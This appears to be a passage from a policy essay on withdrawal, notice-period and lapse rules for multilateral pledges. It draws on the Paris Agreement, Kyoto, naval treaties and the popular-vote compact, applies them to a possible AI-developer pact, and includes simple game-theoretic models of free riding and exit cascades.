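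In *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2018) made the prediction that fits best so far. They argued that the US exit would not undermine other countries' targets, because those targets rest on domestic policy, but worried that losing American finance could weaken ambition in the long run.

### A model of the effect on other countries' effort

Sælen and colleagues built a computer model of 162 actors, counting the European Union as one, to study how far an American exit would reduce what other countries do. Every five years each actor sets a new target based on its initial willingness to act and its response to what others have promised and delivered. A reciprocity setting between 0 and 1 controls that response. At 0.5, a country raises its own contribution by half a percentage point when the others' contributions rise by one point. Other settings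 control how reliably countries meet their targets and how far they trust the reviews.

The researchers compared three cases, in which the United States stays, leaves for one presidential term, or leaves for two consecutive terms. Leaving for one term delays its emission cuts by four years, and leaving for two delays them by ten. They tried 1,054,152 combinations of settings and counted how many kept global emissions within the more generous of two estimates of the budget for 2°C of warming.

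| Share of runs within the 2°C budget | No exit | One-term exit | Two-term exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries never weaken their targets | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Countries may weaken their targets | 0.47% | 0.23% | 0.08% |

A one-term exit roughly halves the share of successful runs, and a two-term exit cuts it by more than four fifths. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. In a fairly optimistic run examined in detail, the exit at first affects mainly American emissions, but from about 2040 it affects other countries' emissions more.

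The result depends heavily on reciprocity, which the researchers could not measure. With reciprocity at zero, the exit has no effect on other countries. The researchers excluded negative values, at which other countries would do more when the United States did less. The model therefore estimates the damage only for cases in which other countries reduce their effort or ignore the exit.

The United States returned after one term and left again almost five years later, so history has matched neither exit scenario. In the model, most of the effect on other countries comes after 2026, so the lack of a visible response by then does not refute the model either. The lack of response is better evidence against a rapid run of withdrawals than against a slow loss of ambition.

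### How much AI changes during a notice period

A year is a fifth of the period between one set of Paris targets and the next, but much more can change in a year for frontier AI developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

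A notice period of *n* months therefore spans *n*/3.6 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*n*/3.6). The last column below multiplies this factor by 27 hours, the longest horizon METR reports for public models on its newer, harder tasks.

| Notice period | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Horizon at the end, from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
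| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | about 270 hours |

During a one-year notice period, the best public models would go from tasks that take a person three or four working days to tasks that take nearly seven working weeks. During a three-month period, they would reach tasks that take a little more than one working week. If the signatories will accept no more than one doubling of task length between a notice and a departure, the notice period can be at most 3.6 months.

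These factors hold only if the trend continues, and they describe the best public models as a group, not the lead that one company would gain by leaving. Still, if a pact restricts training, a company that obeys it through a year's notice may see the models of companies outside the pact improve tenfold, which would give it a strong reason to stop obeying before the year is over.

The doubling time may also change while the pact is in force. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic, a leading developer, is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month doubling time may already reflect some of that acceleration, so halving it might count some of the acceleration twice. But if the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, three months' notice would span 3.2-fold growth and a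 year's notice about 100-fold growth.

A drafter could define the notice period as the time an agreed measure takes to double, instead of a number of months. The period would then shorten automatically as progress accelerated. But the parties would have to agree on the measurement just when one of them wanted to leave, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A period set in months would cause fewer disputes, and the signatories could review it every year.

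### Why neither short nor long notice is safe

If the notice period is very short, the remaining signatories have almost no time to respond to a departure. They can't inspect the leaver, negotiate with it or restart work they had stopped. If they fear this, they may quietly keep that work going while they are still members.

Long notice gives the other members time only if the leaver keeps its pledge until the notice period ends. The United States did little to honour either of its notice periods. In June 2017 Trump vowed to immediately stop carrying out the Paris Agreement at home, 41 months before American membership ended. During the second notice period the United States stopped funding and attending UN climate meetings, including the November 2025 conference in Brazil, according to the article in Resources. Little of this was a clear breach, because the Paris Agreement doesn't oblige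 a country to achieve its target. Similar conduct would breach a company pact with binding limits, but that would help only if the other members could detect the breach and penalise the leaver.

A departing signatory can also use the notice period to gain an advantage over the others without breaking the pledge. A company barred from starting a large training run for a year can spend that year buying chips, hiring researchers and designing the run, then start on the day its obligations end. A longer notice period leaves it better prepared. Its rivals will expect this and have reason to prepare too, so a long notice period could set off the race that the pledge was meant to prevent.

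Keeping an unwilling member inside may also be harmful. Kemp (2017), whom Sælen and colleagues cite, argued that a reluctant United States might do less damage to climate cooperation outside the Paris Agreement than within it. In a company pact, a company serving out its notice might still vote on the rules and see what the others report about their models.

Stricter rules during the notice period would reduce these problems. The pact could suspend the leaver's vote and its access to confidential reports, increase the frequency of inspections, and prohibit specific preparations, such as reserving computing power for a run that the pledge forbids. A deposit would give the leaver something to lose if it broke these rules. The prohibited preparations must be ones an inspector can observe, such as buying chips, which leaves records. Planning a training run may leave none.

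With such rules in place, the notice period can be based on how long the other signatories need to respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they need two weeks to inspect the leaver, four to bargain and six to restart their own work if the talks fail. Twelve weeks' notice would then be enough, during which the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the current rate. If restarting took six months, they would need either a longer notice period or enough staff and computing power on standby to restart sooner.

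## Choosing what happens when membership falls below the threshold

By default, a treaty continues after its membership falls below the activation threshold. Article 55 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets this rule, but it applies only to the number of parties. The Kyoto Protocol would also continue if its parties' share of emissions fell below the threshold, because Article 42 allows a treaty to end only in ways that its own text or the Convention provides, and neither the Protocol nor the Convention has a rule for a fallen share.

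The default protects signatories that want to continue, since other parties' departures don't end the treaty for them. But a signatory that joined only because many others had must keep its pledge in a shrinking group until its own notice period ends. It could try to invoke Article 62, which allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. However, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Parties that wrote an exit clause would struggle to argue that they didn't foresee an exit. A departure also usually changes what the remaining parties get in return for their efforts without changing what they are obliged to do.

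Article 55 applies only "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so drafters can write a different rule. Five existing texts do this or come close enough to serve as models.

| What happens | Example | Needed to start | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge ends at the activation number | Convention on the Political Rights of Women | 6 states | Fewer than 6 remain |
| The pledge ends at a lower number | Genocide Convention | 20 states | Fewer than 16 remain |
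| One exit ends it for everyone | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | All 5 signatories | Any party gives notice |
| The limits loosen in proportion | London Naval Treaty, 1930 | 3 naval powers | An outsider's shipbuilding threatens a party |
| The pledge is dormant until enough members return | National Popular Vote Interstate Compact | 270 electoral votes | Members hold fewer than 270 on 20 July of an election year |

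### Ending the pledge at a fixed number

The United Nations' *Convention on the Political Rights of Women* (1953) commits its parties to let women vote and hold public office on equal terms with men. It needed six states to take effect. If a withdrawal leaves fewer than six parties, the convention ends under Article VIII on the day that withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawals take a year, so the remaining parties would know the date well in advance.

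The rule protects signatories from having to keep the pledge in a smaller group than the one they agreed to join. Its weakness is that when exactly six states belong, any one of them can end the convention for the other five by leaving.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 needed 20 parties to take effect, and it ends if withdrawals leave fewer than 16, under Article XV of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2023). Parties can leave only at the end of a fixed period. The first period lasted ten years from January 1951, and each later one lasts five, so the current period runs until January 2031. To leave then, a party must give notice at least six months before that date.

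Fixed exit dates make a reversion rule more useful. If many parties gave notice on the last permitted day, the others would miss the deadline and have to stay for another five years in whatever group was left. Article XV of the Genocide Convention releases them if that group has fewer than 16 members. That is unlikely, because the United Nations' status list, *Convention pour la prévention et la répression du crime de génocide*, shows 153 parties, and 138 of them would have to leave.

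Such a rule is odd in these two conventions, because governments owe their duties under both mainly to people, and only secondarily to one another. Women in one country don't need the vote any less because another country has withdrawn. The International Court of Justice made a similar point in 1951, when it advised that parties to the Genocide Convention have a common interest in its purpose and no individual interests. Letting either convention lapse would therefore free governments from duties at the expense of the people it protects. General international law would still prohibit genocide, but states would lose the Genocide Convention's machinery, including Article IX, which lets one party take another to the Court.

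A lapse rule makes more sense where each signatory accepts a burden only because the others accept it too, as in arms control.

### Letting one exit end the pledge for everyone

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. All five had to ratify it before it took effect. Under Article XXIII (FCDO 1924), any of them could end it for all five by giving two years' notice, but the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. All five had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

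Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. It objected to the treaty's ratios, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and that none had agreed. Japan's one-sentence formal notice, which *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints, was enough on its own to end the treaty for all five parties.

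This rule protects each party from having to limit its own fleet while a rival builds freely. Because everyone's obligations end on the same day, the party that leaves gets no legal head start. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. Japan began the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, that November.

But the rule also ended the limits between Britain and the United States, which neither had asked to end. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), called the notice a source of "genuine regret" and pointed out that two years remained for negotiation. In that time, negotiators did not persuade Japan to accept a ratio or replace what the treaty had provided. By September 1936, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), that year's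 naval conference had entirely abandoned limits on the size of fleets.

Any party can use such a clause to demand better terms by threatening to leave and end the whole pledge. A drafter can weaken that threat by letting the remaining signatories vote, within a few months of a withdrawal notice, to keep the pledge in force among themselves. A departure would then end the pledge only if the others wanted that.

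### Loosening the limits in proportion

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy could not settle their differences and did not accept those limits. The other three worried about what outsiders might build, so they added Article 21, known as the escalator clause.

The clause works in three steps, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. A party first decides that new shipbuilding by a power outside the limits has materially affected its security. It then notifies the other two parties of the extra tonnage it needs, with reasons, and may go ahead. The other two may make a proportionate increase in the same categories of ship. An outsider's shipbuilding triggers the clause, so it doesn't cover a member's exit, but drafters could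 adapt it to do so.

The parties used it in the treaty's last six months. In July 1936 Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons, an increase of 27 per cent. The United States had the same limit and claimed the same extra tonnage. Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so a proportionate increase would have been about 28,000 tons. Japan also claimed submarines, although Britain had specified only destroyers. Bingham, the American ambassador in London, put this claim at 15,598 tons of old submarines, about 30 per cent above Japan's submarine limit, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*. He reported that the British could not see how Japan had reached its figures.

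The three governments settled the matter by loosening the clause. In December Japan offered to invoke Article 21 in its own right, citing the needs of national defence. The American reply, attached to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, accepted that Japan was the sole judge of those needs. The same month, the British navy minister told Parliament that Britain would use the article to keep five old cruisers. According to Hansard (1936), he cited the "deterioration of the general international situation", although Article 21 requires new construction by an outside power. The United States had said that it would not object.

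All of this concerned old ships, in a treaty due to expire on 31 December, so it is weak evidence about whether an escalator can keep a pact together for years. It supports more strongly the conclusion that a condition soon loses its meaning if each party decides for itself whether it is met.

A formula avoids that problem. It could reduce each remaining signatory's obligation by the fraction of the original membership, measured by size, that has left. Under Kyoto, the countries with targets accounted for 63.9 per cent of the emissions that the threshold counted. Canada had 3.3 points of that, or about a twentieth, so under this formula its exit would have reduced a 6 per cent cut to 5.7 per cent. If Russia, with 17.4 points, had left instead, the cut would have fallen to 4.4 per cent.

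The remaining signatories would then carry a smaller burden as they get less in return, and the pledge would weaken gradually rather than end all at once. But every reduction also makes the pledge less valuable to the members who stay. The method also works only for commitments about quantities, such as a limit on shipbuilding that can be raised by 5 per cent, and not for a ban on testing a weapon, which a signatory can't partly observe.

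### Suspending the pledge until enough members return

In US presidential elections, each state has a number of electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of them to the candidate who wins there. States in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact agree to give theirs to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once they together hold a majority (270 of 538).

Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* (2011), one of the identical laws that member states have passed, the compact governs an election only if its members hold a majority of electoral votes on 20 July of the election year. If they don't, each state uses its ordinary rules. The compact stays in law and can govern a later election without anybody signing it again.

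The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact has never taken effect. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*, 2026), bringing the total to 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the threshold (National Popular Vote, *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*). According to NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026), Democrats will control the governments of five more states, with a combined 61 electoral votes, after the November 2026 elections. It is unclear whether those states will join, since all five are battlegrounds that would give up their outsized influence.

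If all five did, the members would hold 283 votes, and the slack would be 13. Virginia, which has 13, could then leave without affecting the others. Losing New Jersey, which has 14, would suspend the compact, as would losing Michigan, Pennsylvania, Illinois, New York or California.

Like a lapse, suspension protects the members from acting alone, but it also spares them from rebuilding the agreement afterwards. Its main weakness is timing, because the members need to know, before the campaign is far advanced, which rules apply. The compact therefore delays any withdrawal made in the last six months of a president's term, which begin on 20 July, until the next president has qualified for office.

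A state could still withdraw on 19 July and switch off the compact less than four months before the vote. After that date, the limit on withdrawal prevents this only if it is enforceable. John Samples of the Cato Institute, a think tank, has suggested that a state might withdraw once it knows the result. National Popular Vote, which backs the compact, replies in *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* that courts treat compacts between states as contracts and have never let a state leave one except on the compact's own terms. It adds that federal law requires states to appoint electors under laws passed before election day.

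The federal law is a strong answer to Samples, but it doesn't cover a state that withdraws in August. Only the compact's own limit on withdrawal would stop that state, and that limit holds only if the compact is valid. Some legal scholars think the compact may be unconstitutional without the consent of Congress. If they are right, the backers' argument about contracts fails.

While a treaty is suspended, Article 72 of the Vienna Convention bars the parties from doing anything that would tend to obstruct its resumption. Drafters of other pacts could copy this safeguard. Without it, signatories might use the suspension to do things they cannot later undo.

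### Kyoto and Paris with a 55 per cent reversion rule

Suppose each climate treaty had ended as soon as its members accounted for less than 55 per cent of the fixed emissions total used for its activation threshold. The shares in the table come from the official lists behind those totals. By the time Canada left Kyoto, every country on the Kyoto list except the United States had ratified.

| Departure | Members' share before | Leaver's share | Share after | Would the treaty have ended? |
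|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada from Kyoto | 63.9% | 3.3% | 60.6% | No |
| Japan from Kyoto, if it had left instead | 63.9% | 8.5% | 55.4% | No |
| Russia from Kyoto, if it had left instead | 63.9% | 17.4% | 46.5% | Yes |
| United States from Paris, 2020 | about 97% | 17.9% | about 79% | No |
| United States from Paris, 2026 | about 99% | 17.9% | about 81% | No |

Canada's exit would not have ended Kyoto, but it would have made the protocol more fragile. The margin above the threshold would have fallen from 8.9 percentage points to 5.6, so a later exit by either Japan or Germany (Germany had 7.4 per cent) would have taken membership below the threshold, as Russia's exit already would have.

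Russia's exit would, perversely, have ended the protocol for everyone. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed. Its departure would have removed a target that required no cuts, yet the rule would have cancelled the European Union's and Japan's targets, which did require them. A rule based on shares of emissions can have this effect because those shares measure a member's size rather than how much it has agreed to do.

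Paris would have survived both American exits easily. Even if China, with 20.1 per cent of emissions, had followed the United States in 2026, the remaining members would have accounted for about 61 per cent. A third large emitter, such as Russia with 7.5 per cent, would also have had to leave for the total to fall below the threshold. In October 2016, when the agreement had just qualified to take effect, its members accounted for only about 57 per cent, and an American departure would have taken them far below the threshold. The minimum stay prevented any party from leaving that early, and nearly every country had joined by the time it expired.

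The counterfactual also shows that a reversion rule that counts members can miss a large loss. The members' share on paper remained 60.6 per cent after Canada's exit because Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in Kyoto without taking second targets. The countries on the list that took new targets accounted for only about 34.5 per cent. This loss was far larger than the one from Canada's exit. To track how much of the pledge survives, the rule has to count only signatories with a current obligation.

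### Counting heads or counting shares

Counting signatories is simple and gives each one the same weight. It works well when the signatories are of similar size, or when the pledge is a statement of principle whose force comes from the number of states behind it. For a pledge with very unequal members, the count can be almost meaningless. The Paris Agreement had 194 parties after the second US withdrawal, so another 140 would have had to leave to trigger a rule that ended it below 55 parties. The United States, China, India, Russia and the whole European Union could all leave without bringing membership close to that threshold.

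A share threshold would reflect those losses, but it gives large members much more power than small ones. Under the 55 per cent rule, Russia alone could have ended Kyoto, while dozens of small countries could have left without ending it. A large member can use this power as a threat in negotiations, as in the Washington treaty.

The drafter also has to specify which total the share is based on and when to measure the share. A fixed total, as in Kyoto and Paris, prevents later arguments but goes out of date. China's entry in the Paris list was for 2005 and India's for 2000, so both countries count for less than their current emissions would justify. If the total is updated, membership can fall below the threshold even though nobody has left. This could happen to the popular vote compact, because each census redistributes electoral votes among the states. It could also happen in a pact whose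 outsiders grow faster than its members. In that case the drop may be useful, because members can see from it that their restraint now covers less of the problem.

Drafters can combine the two tests, as both climate treaties do for activation, but they must then choose whether the pledge ends when either test fails or only when both do. Russia's exit would end Kyoto under the first rule, but not under the second, because more than 190 parties would remain.

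### Leaving a gap between activation and lapse

If a pledge starts and stops at the same membership level, small changes in membership can turn it on and off repeatedly. Setting a lower threshold for suspension reduces this risk, just as a thermostat avoids constant switching by starting and stopping the heating at different temperatures. The table shows two versions of an invented pact that needs 20 members to start. One is suspended whenever membership falls below 20, while the other is suspended only below 16, the minimum in the Genocide Convention, and then needs 20 to restart.

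| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Suspended below 20 | on | off | on | off | on | off | off | on |
| Suspended below 16, restarts at 20 | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | on |

After it first takes effect, the pact with a single level switches six times in eight years, and the pact with a gap switches twice. Each switch is costly if signatories have to dismiss staff, close factories or cancel projects when the pledge returns. If they expect frequent switches, they may never fully comply. A rule that ends the pledge permanently prevents repeated switching but makes the gap even more important, because without the gap a single departure in year 2 would have ended the pact.

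If a pledge lapses at a lower membership than it needed to start, some signatories must keep it in a smaller group than they originally required. It should therefore lapse no later than the point at which the remaining members would be better off without it. In McEvoy's example, a group of three still gains from the pledge, but a group of two would lose. Such a pact could start at five members and end below three, so that it survives two departures without ever holding members to a pledge that leaves them worse off. A wide gap between the starting and lapse levels also lets more members leave without ending the pledge, which gives them less reason to stay.

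Applying the Genocide Convention's ratio of 16 to 20 to Kyoto's activation threshold of 55 per cent would give a lapse level of 44 per cent. The protocol would then have survived Russia's exit, leaving 46.5 per cent, but not the exit of both Russia and Canada, leaving 43.2 per cent.

A drafter can also let the pledge lapse only if membership stays below the threshold for a set period, such as six months. This gives the remaining signatories time to recruit a replacement or win back the one that left. It also obliges them to keep the pledge with too few members in the meantime, so a delay is safest where a short period of one-sided restraint does little harm.

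## Working out whether one exit will cause others

One exit changes what the remaining signatories gain by staying, and can make them more or less likely to leave. If the pact lapses below a certain size, one exit may leave it with just enough members to survive, which gives each of them a reason to stay. But one exit may start a cascade if restraint puts a firm at a greater disadvantage as more rivals abandon it. A small model with six firms is enough to work out which outcome to expect.

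### What a lapse rule does to the gain from leaving

In McEvoy's model, each contribution costs the contributing firm *c* and is worth *b* to every firm, inside or outside the pact. With six firms, *b* = 3 and *c* = 10, each member of a full pact earns 18 − 10 = 8. If one firm leaves and the others keep contributing, the leaver earns 15, a gain of 7. The gain would be the same in a pact of five or four.

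Without a reversion rule, then, every member has a reason to leave even if no one else has left. Such a pact could empty quickly, but that wouldn't be a cascade, because no departure would give the next firm a new reason to leave.

Suppose the pact lapses if membership falls below *k*. If the pact has exactly *k* members, a member that leaves gets nothing and so loses its payoff of *kb* − *c*. A member of a larger pact still gains 7 by leaving.

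| Lapses below | Slack with six members | Leaving the pact of six | Leaving once the slack is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 members | 2 | gains 7 | loses 2 |
| 5 members | 1 | gains 7 | loses 5 |
| 6 members | 0 | loses 8 | loses 8 |

If *k* is 5, exactly one firm can free ride. Its exit makes the other five pivotal, which makes further opportunistic exits less likely. Each firm would like to be the one outside. Barrett compares this to the game of chicken, and notes that if countries choose one after another, the first to choose stay out and the last ones join. With exits, the chance to free ride goes to whichever firm gives notice first. All six firms therefore have a reason to hurry when the slack is one, and a minimum stay only sets the date when they start competing to give notice first.

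Even a firm that intends to free ride may support a lapse rule. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model countries that choose a minimum membership, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. They find that a binding minimum can sustain a coalition of some of the countries, and that countries that don't intend to sign may still vote for it. In the six-firm example, a future free rider earns 12 if four others must stay in and 15 if five must, but it can't free ride if all six must stay, so it would argue for five. Carraro and colleagues study the minimum for a treaty to take effect, so their result applies to exits only if the pact also lapses below that minimum.

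Loosening the limits in proportion has a milder effect. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that in many models of environmental treaties, members do less when the group shrinks, so a departure hurts both the leaver and the members who respond to it. Suppose each member scales its effort to the fraction of the six firms still in the pact. If one leaves, the other five each do five sixths of what they did before, and the leaver earns 12.5 instead of 15. Its gain from leaving falls from 7 to 4.5, so it still earns more by leaving than by staying.

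### Whether the others would really stop

The table assumes that the pact ends when the rule requires it to. But suppose one of five members leaves and the pact lapses. The other four would each earn 12 − 10 = 2 by signing a new pact among themselves, and would earn nothing otherwise. A member that expects them to do this will leave, because it would earn 12 a year outside the pact and 5 inside.

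Barrett requires that the members who must carry out a treaty's threatened punishment cannot do better, as a group, by dropping it. In his model, the only stable membership is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*, here four. If one of the four left, the other three would each lose 1 by carrying on, so they would stop. A lapse level of four therefore needs no legal mechanism to be believable, but it lets two of the six firms leave without ending the commitment.

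Levels of five or six deter exits only if the remaining firms can't restart the pact quickly. If *T* years of the pact remain and a replacement takes *D* years to agree, a firm that leaves earns 12 for *T* − *D* years, whereas staying would earn it 5 for all *T* years. It is deterred if *D* is at least seven twelfths of *T*, which is seven months when one year remains and nearly three years when five remain. A drafter who wants a strict lapse rule to deter exits should avoid a clause that lets the remaining members revive the pact by a simple vote, but such a vote is also the best protection against a member that threatens to end the pact for everyone.

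Barrett confines his theory to states. He observes that firms legally allowed to cooperate can write a contract that courts will enforce, so they need not rely on threats alone. If the law forbids cooperation, firms may be unable to negotiate openly. A lapsed pact would then be hard to restart, so the threat of a lapse would be more believable.

### Departures for outside reasons

Signatories also leave for reasons unrelated to free riding, such as a merger, a bankruptcy or a change of government. Suppose each of the six has a 10 per cent chance a year of leaving in this way, independently of the others, and nobody replaces those that leave.

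If each of six firms independently has a 10% chance of leaving during the year, a pact that needs all six survives the year with probability 0.9⁶, or 0.53. A pact that needs only five also survives if exactly one firm leaves, which adds 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 0.35, for a total of 0.89. But if one firm has already left to free ride, that pact needs all five that remain, and the probability falls to 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

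| Lapses below | One year, if nobody free rides | One year, after free riders use the slack | Five years, if nobody free rides | Five years, after free riders use the slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 members | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 members | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 4 members | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

The central trade-off in choosing a lapse level is between deterring opportunistic exits and surviving accidental ones. More slack helps the pact survive an accidental exit, but it also makes leaving more attractive to opportunists.

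Whether a strict lapse rule is better than one with slack depends on the period considered and on whether firms free ride. When free riders use all the slack, the six firms together gain 48 a year under a lapse level of six, 40 under five and 32 under four. Multiplying these gains by the pact's chance of surviving one year gives 25.5, 23.6 and 21.0, so the strictest rule is best. Over five years, counting only the years the pact completes, the totals are 52, 54 and 54, so strictness has no advantage. If the firms are not inclined to free ride, slack is clearly worth having.

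The trade-off is sharp because one rule serves two purposes. If a forfeitable deposit removes the 7 a year that a firm gains by leaving, no firm wants to use the slack. The pact can then be set to lapse only if fewer than four firms remain, and it survives a year with probability 0.98. However, as described earlier, a large deposit discourages firms from signing.

Whether the risks are independent matters as much as their size. Köke and Lange (2013), in *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty*, study agreements that governments have signed but that voters or parliaments may reject. It can be best to require only some countries to ratify if their risks of rejection are independent, but it is best to require all of them if the same shock affects every country, because then either all will ratify or none will. The same reasoning applies to exits. If the 10 per cent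 risk came from a single event, such as a recession that drove out all six firms together, the pact would survive the year with probability 0.90 at any lapse level, so slack would give no protection.

In Köke and Lange's model, countries choose the minimum that gives the largest expected number of participants, which is the minimum multiplied by the chance of reaching it. For the six firms, the expected number is 3.2 with a minimum of six, 4.4 with five and 3.9 with four, so five is best. The calculation relies on reserves, which are countries that would ratify if needed but stay out because enough others are willing.

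A free rider can serve as such a reserve. When *k* is 5 and one of the five members goes bankrupt, the outside firm earns 5 by returning and nothing if the pact lapses. If the pact gives that firm a few months to return before the lapse, the pact's chance of surviving the year rises from 0.59 back to 0.89. But a member may leave on purpose, expecting the outside firm to take its place.

### How a cascade spreads

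So far all six firms have been identical. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) stud ​ies groups whose members differ in how many others must act before they do. It imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One will riot whatever the others do, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person still breaks the window but nobody joins in.

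The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what the crowd does. A pact may collapse even if most of its members were loyal, and a pact that holds might have collapsed if just one firm had been more willing to leave.

To apply this to a pact, let each signatory leave when total membership, counting itself, falls below its own minimum. Suppose the six minimums are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2. All six firms are content while all six are in. Then one of the firms with a minimum of 2 leaves for outside reasons:

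1. Five firms remain, so the firm that requires six leaves.
2. Four remain, so the firm that requires five leaves.
3. Three remain, so the firm that requires four leaves.
4. Two remain, so the firm that requires three leaves.
5. One remains. It requires two, so it leaves as well.

If the minimum of 5 were 4 instead, the firm that requires six would still leave, but the remaining four would have minimums of 4, 4, 3 and 2, so they would all stay.

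It also matters who leaves first. With the original minimums, the results are as follows.

| Minimum of the first firm to leave | Members at the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 |

If the most demanding firm leaves, no others follow, because none of them needed six members. The most tolerant firm's exit does the most damage, because that firm was one of the few that would have stayed in a small group. An observer who watches only the signatory that complains most may therefore miss a more damaging exit.

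A shortcut for larger pacts is to find the largest number *m* for which at least *m* of the firms remaining after the first exit have a minimum of *m* or less. The cascade stops when *m* firms are left. If no such number exists, every firm leaves.

### Where the minimums come from

In the basic model, no firm has a minimum of this kind, because a firm always gains 7 by leaving. Membership affects a firm's decision only if the cost of staying or the penalty for leaving changes as other firms leave.

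Competition from firms outside the pact can make staying less profitable. Suppose each outsider takes customers worth 2 from every firm inside, so that the gain from leaving is 7 with no outsiders, 9 with one, 11 with two, and so on. Suppose also that the six firms would lose 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 16 in deposits and reputation by leaving. The firm that would lose 8 stays while there are no outsiders and leaves when there is one, so its minimum is six members. The others' minimums are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, as in the example. Raising the second firm's loss from 10 to 12, perhaps with a slightly larger deposit, lowers its minimum to four and stops the cascade at four members, so a larger deposit from the right firm can do as much as a general increase.

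Penalties can weaken as the group that imposes them shrinks. Barrett notes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when members impose trade sanctions on outsiders, each country prefers to take part if enough others do. Suppose a member gains 7 by leaving a pact, but each remaining member can impose a loss of 2 on it. In a pact of six, a member that left would lose 10 to sanctions, so it stays. In a pact of five, it would lose 8 and still stays. In a pact of four, it would lose only 6, so every member wants to leave.

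This pact can absorb one accidental exit but not two. Because nobody wants to use this slack, the pact has a 0.89 chance of surviving a year, compared with 0.59 for a lapse rule with a free rider already outside. However, it gives little warning of collapse, because the first departure causes no others and may make the pact look solid, even though a second would end it.

### When one signatory is much larger

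Suppose one firm is three times the size of the others. It does three units of work at a cost of 30, and it values each unit at 9 because it has three times as much at stake. Three small firms each do one unit at a cost of 10 and value each unit at 3. The total is still six units, so each small firm still earns 8, and the large one earns 54 − 30 = 24.

A small firm can still gain 7 by leaving. If the large firm leaves, the three small ones would each earn 9 − 10 = −1 by continuing, so they stop, and the large firm loses the 24 it was earning. The large firm is pivotal even without a written rule, so it has a strong reason to stay. If it leaves anyway, for reasons the model omits, the pact collapses. With the same 10 per cent annual risk, a pact of six equal firms that needs four units survives the year with probability 0.98. This pact's probability is only 0.90, the chance that the large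 firm stays, and no lapse level can raise it. A drafter should therefore recalculate slack for each possible leaver instead of quoting one figure for the pact.

The large firm has a reason to stay only because it has more at stake than the small firms. If it also valued each unit at only 3, it would lose 12 inside the pact (18 − 30 = −12) and would leave, or never sign, unless the others paid it.

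Other members may also react more strongly to a large firm's exit than to a small one's. Granovetter gives the example of a person who will riot once half the crowd is rioting, and who counts each friend as two people. If he has no friends in a crowd of 100, 48 rioters are too few for him to join. If 20 of the crowd are his friends and 15 of them are among the 48, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. The same weighting would extend the cascade among the six firms with minimums 6, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, which stopped with four members left. If the others count the first exit as the loss of two members, the firm that requires six leaves, then both firms that require four, and then the last two.

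The loss of a large party may lead to weaker terms instead of more departures. The American refusal to ratify Kyoto provides some evidence of this, though it was not a withdrawal. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recounts that Canada and Japan then worried that industry would move to countries without limits. They insisted on generous credit for the carbon absorbed by their forests and land as a condition of ratifying. The concession kept them in but reduced what the treaty achieved.

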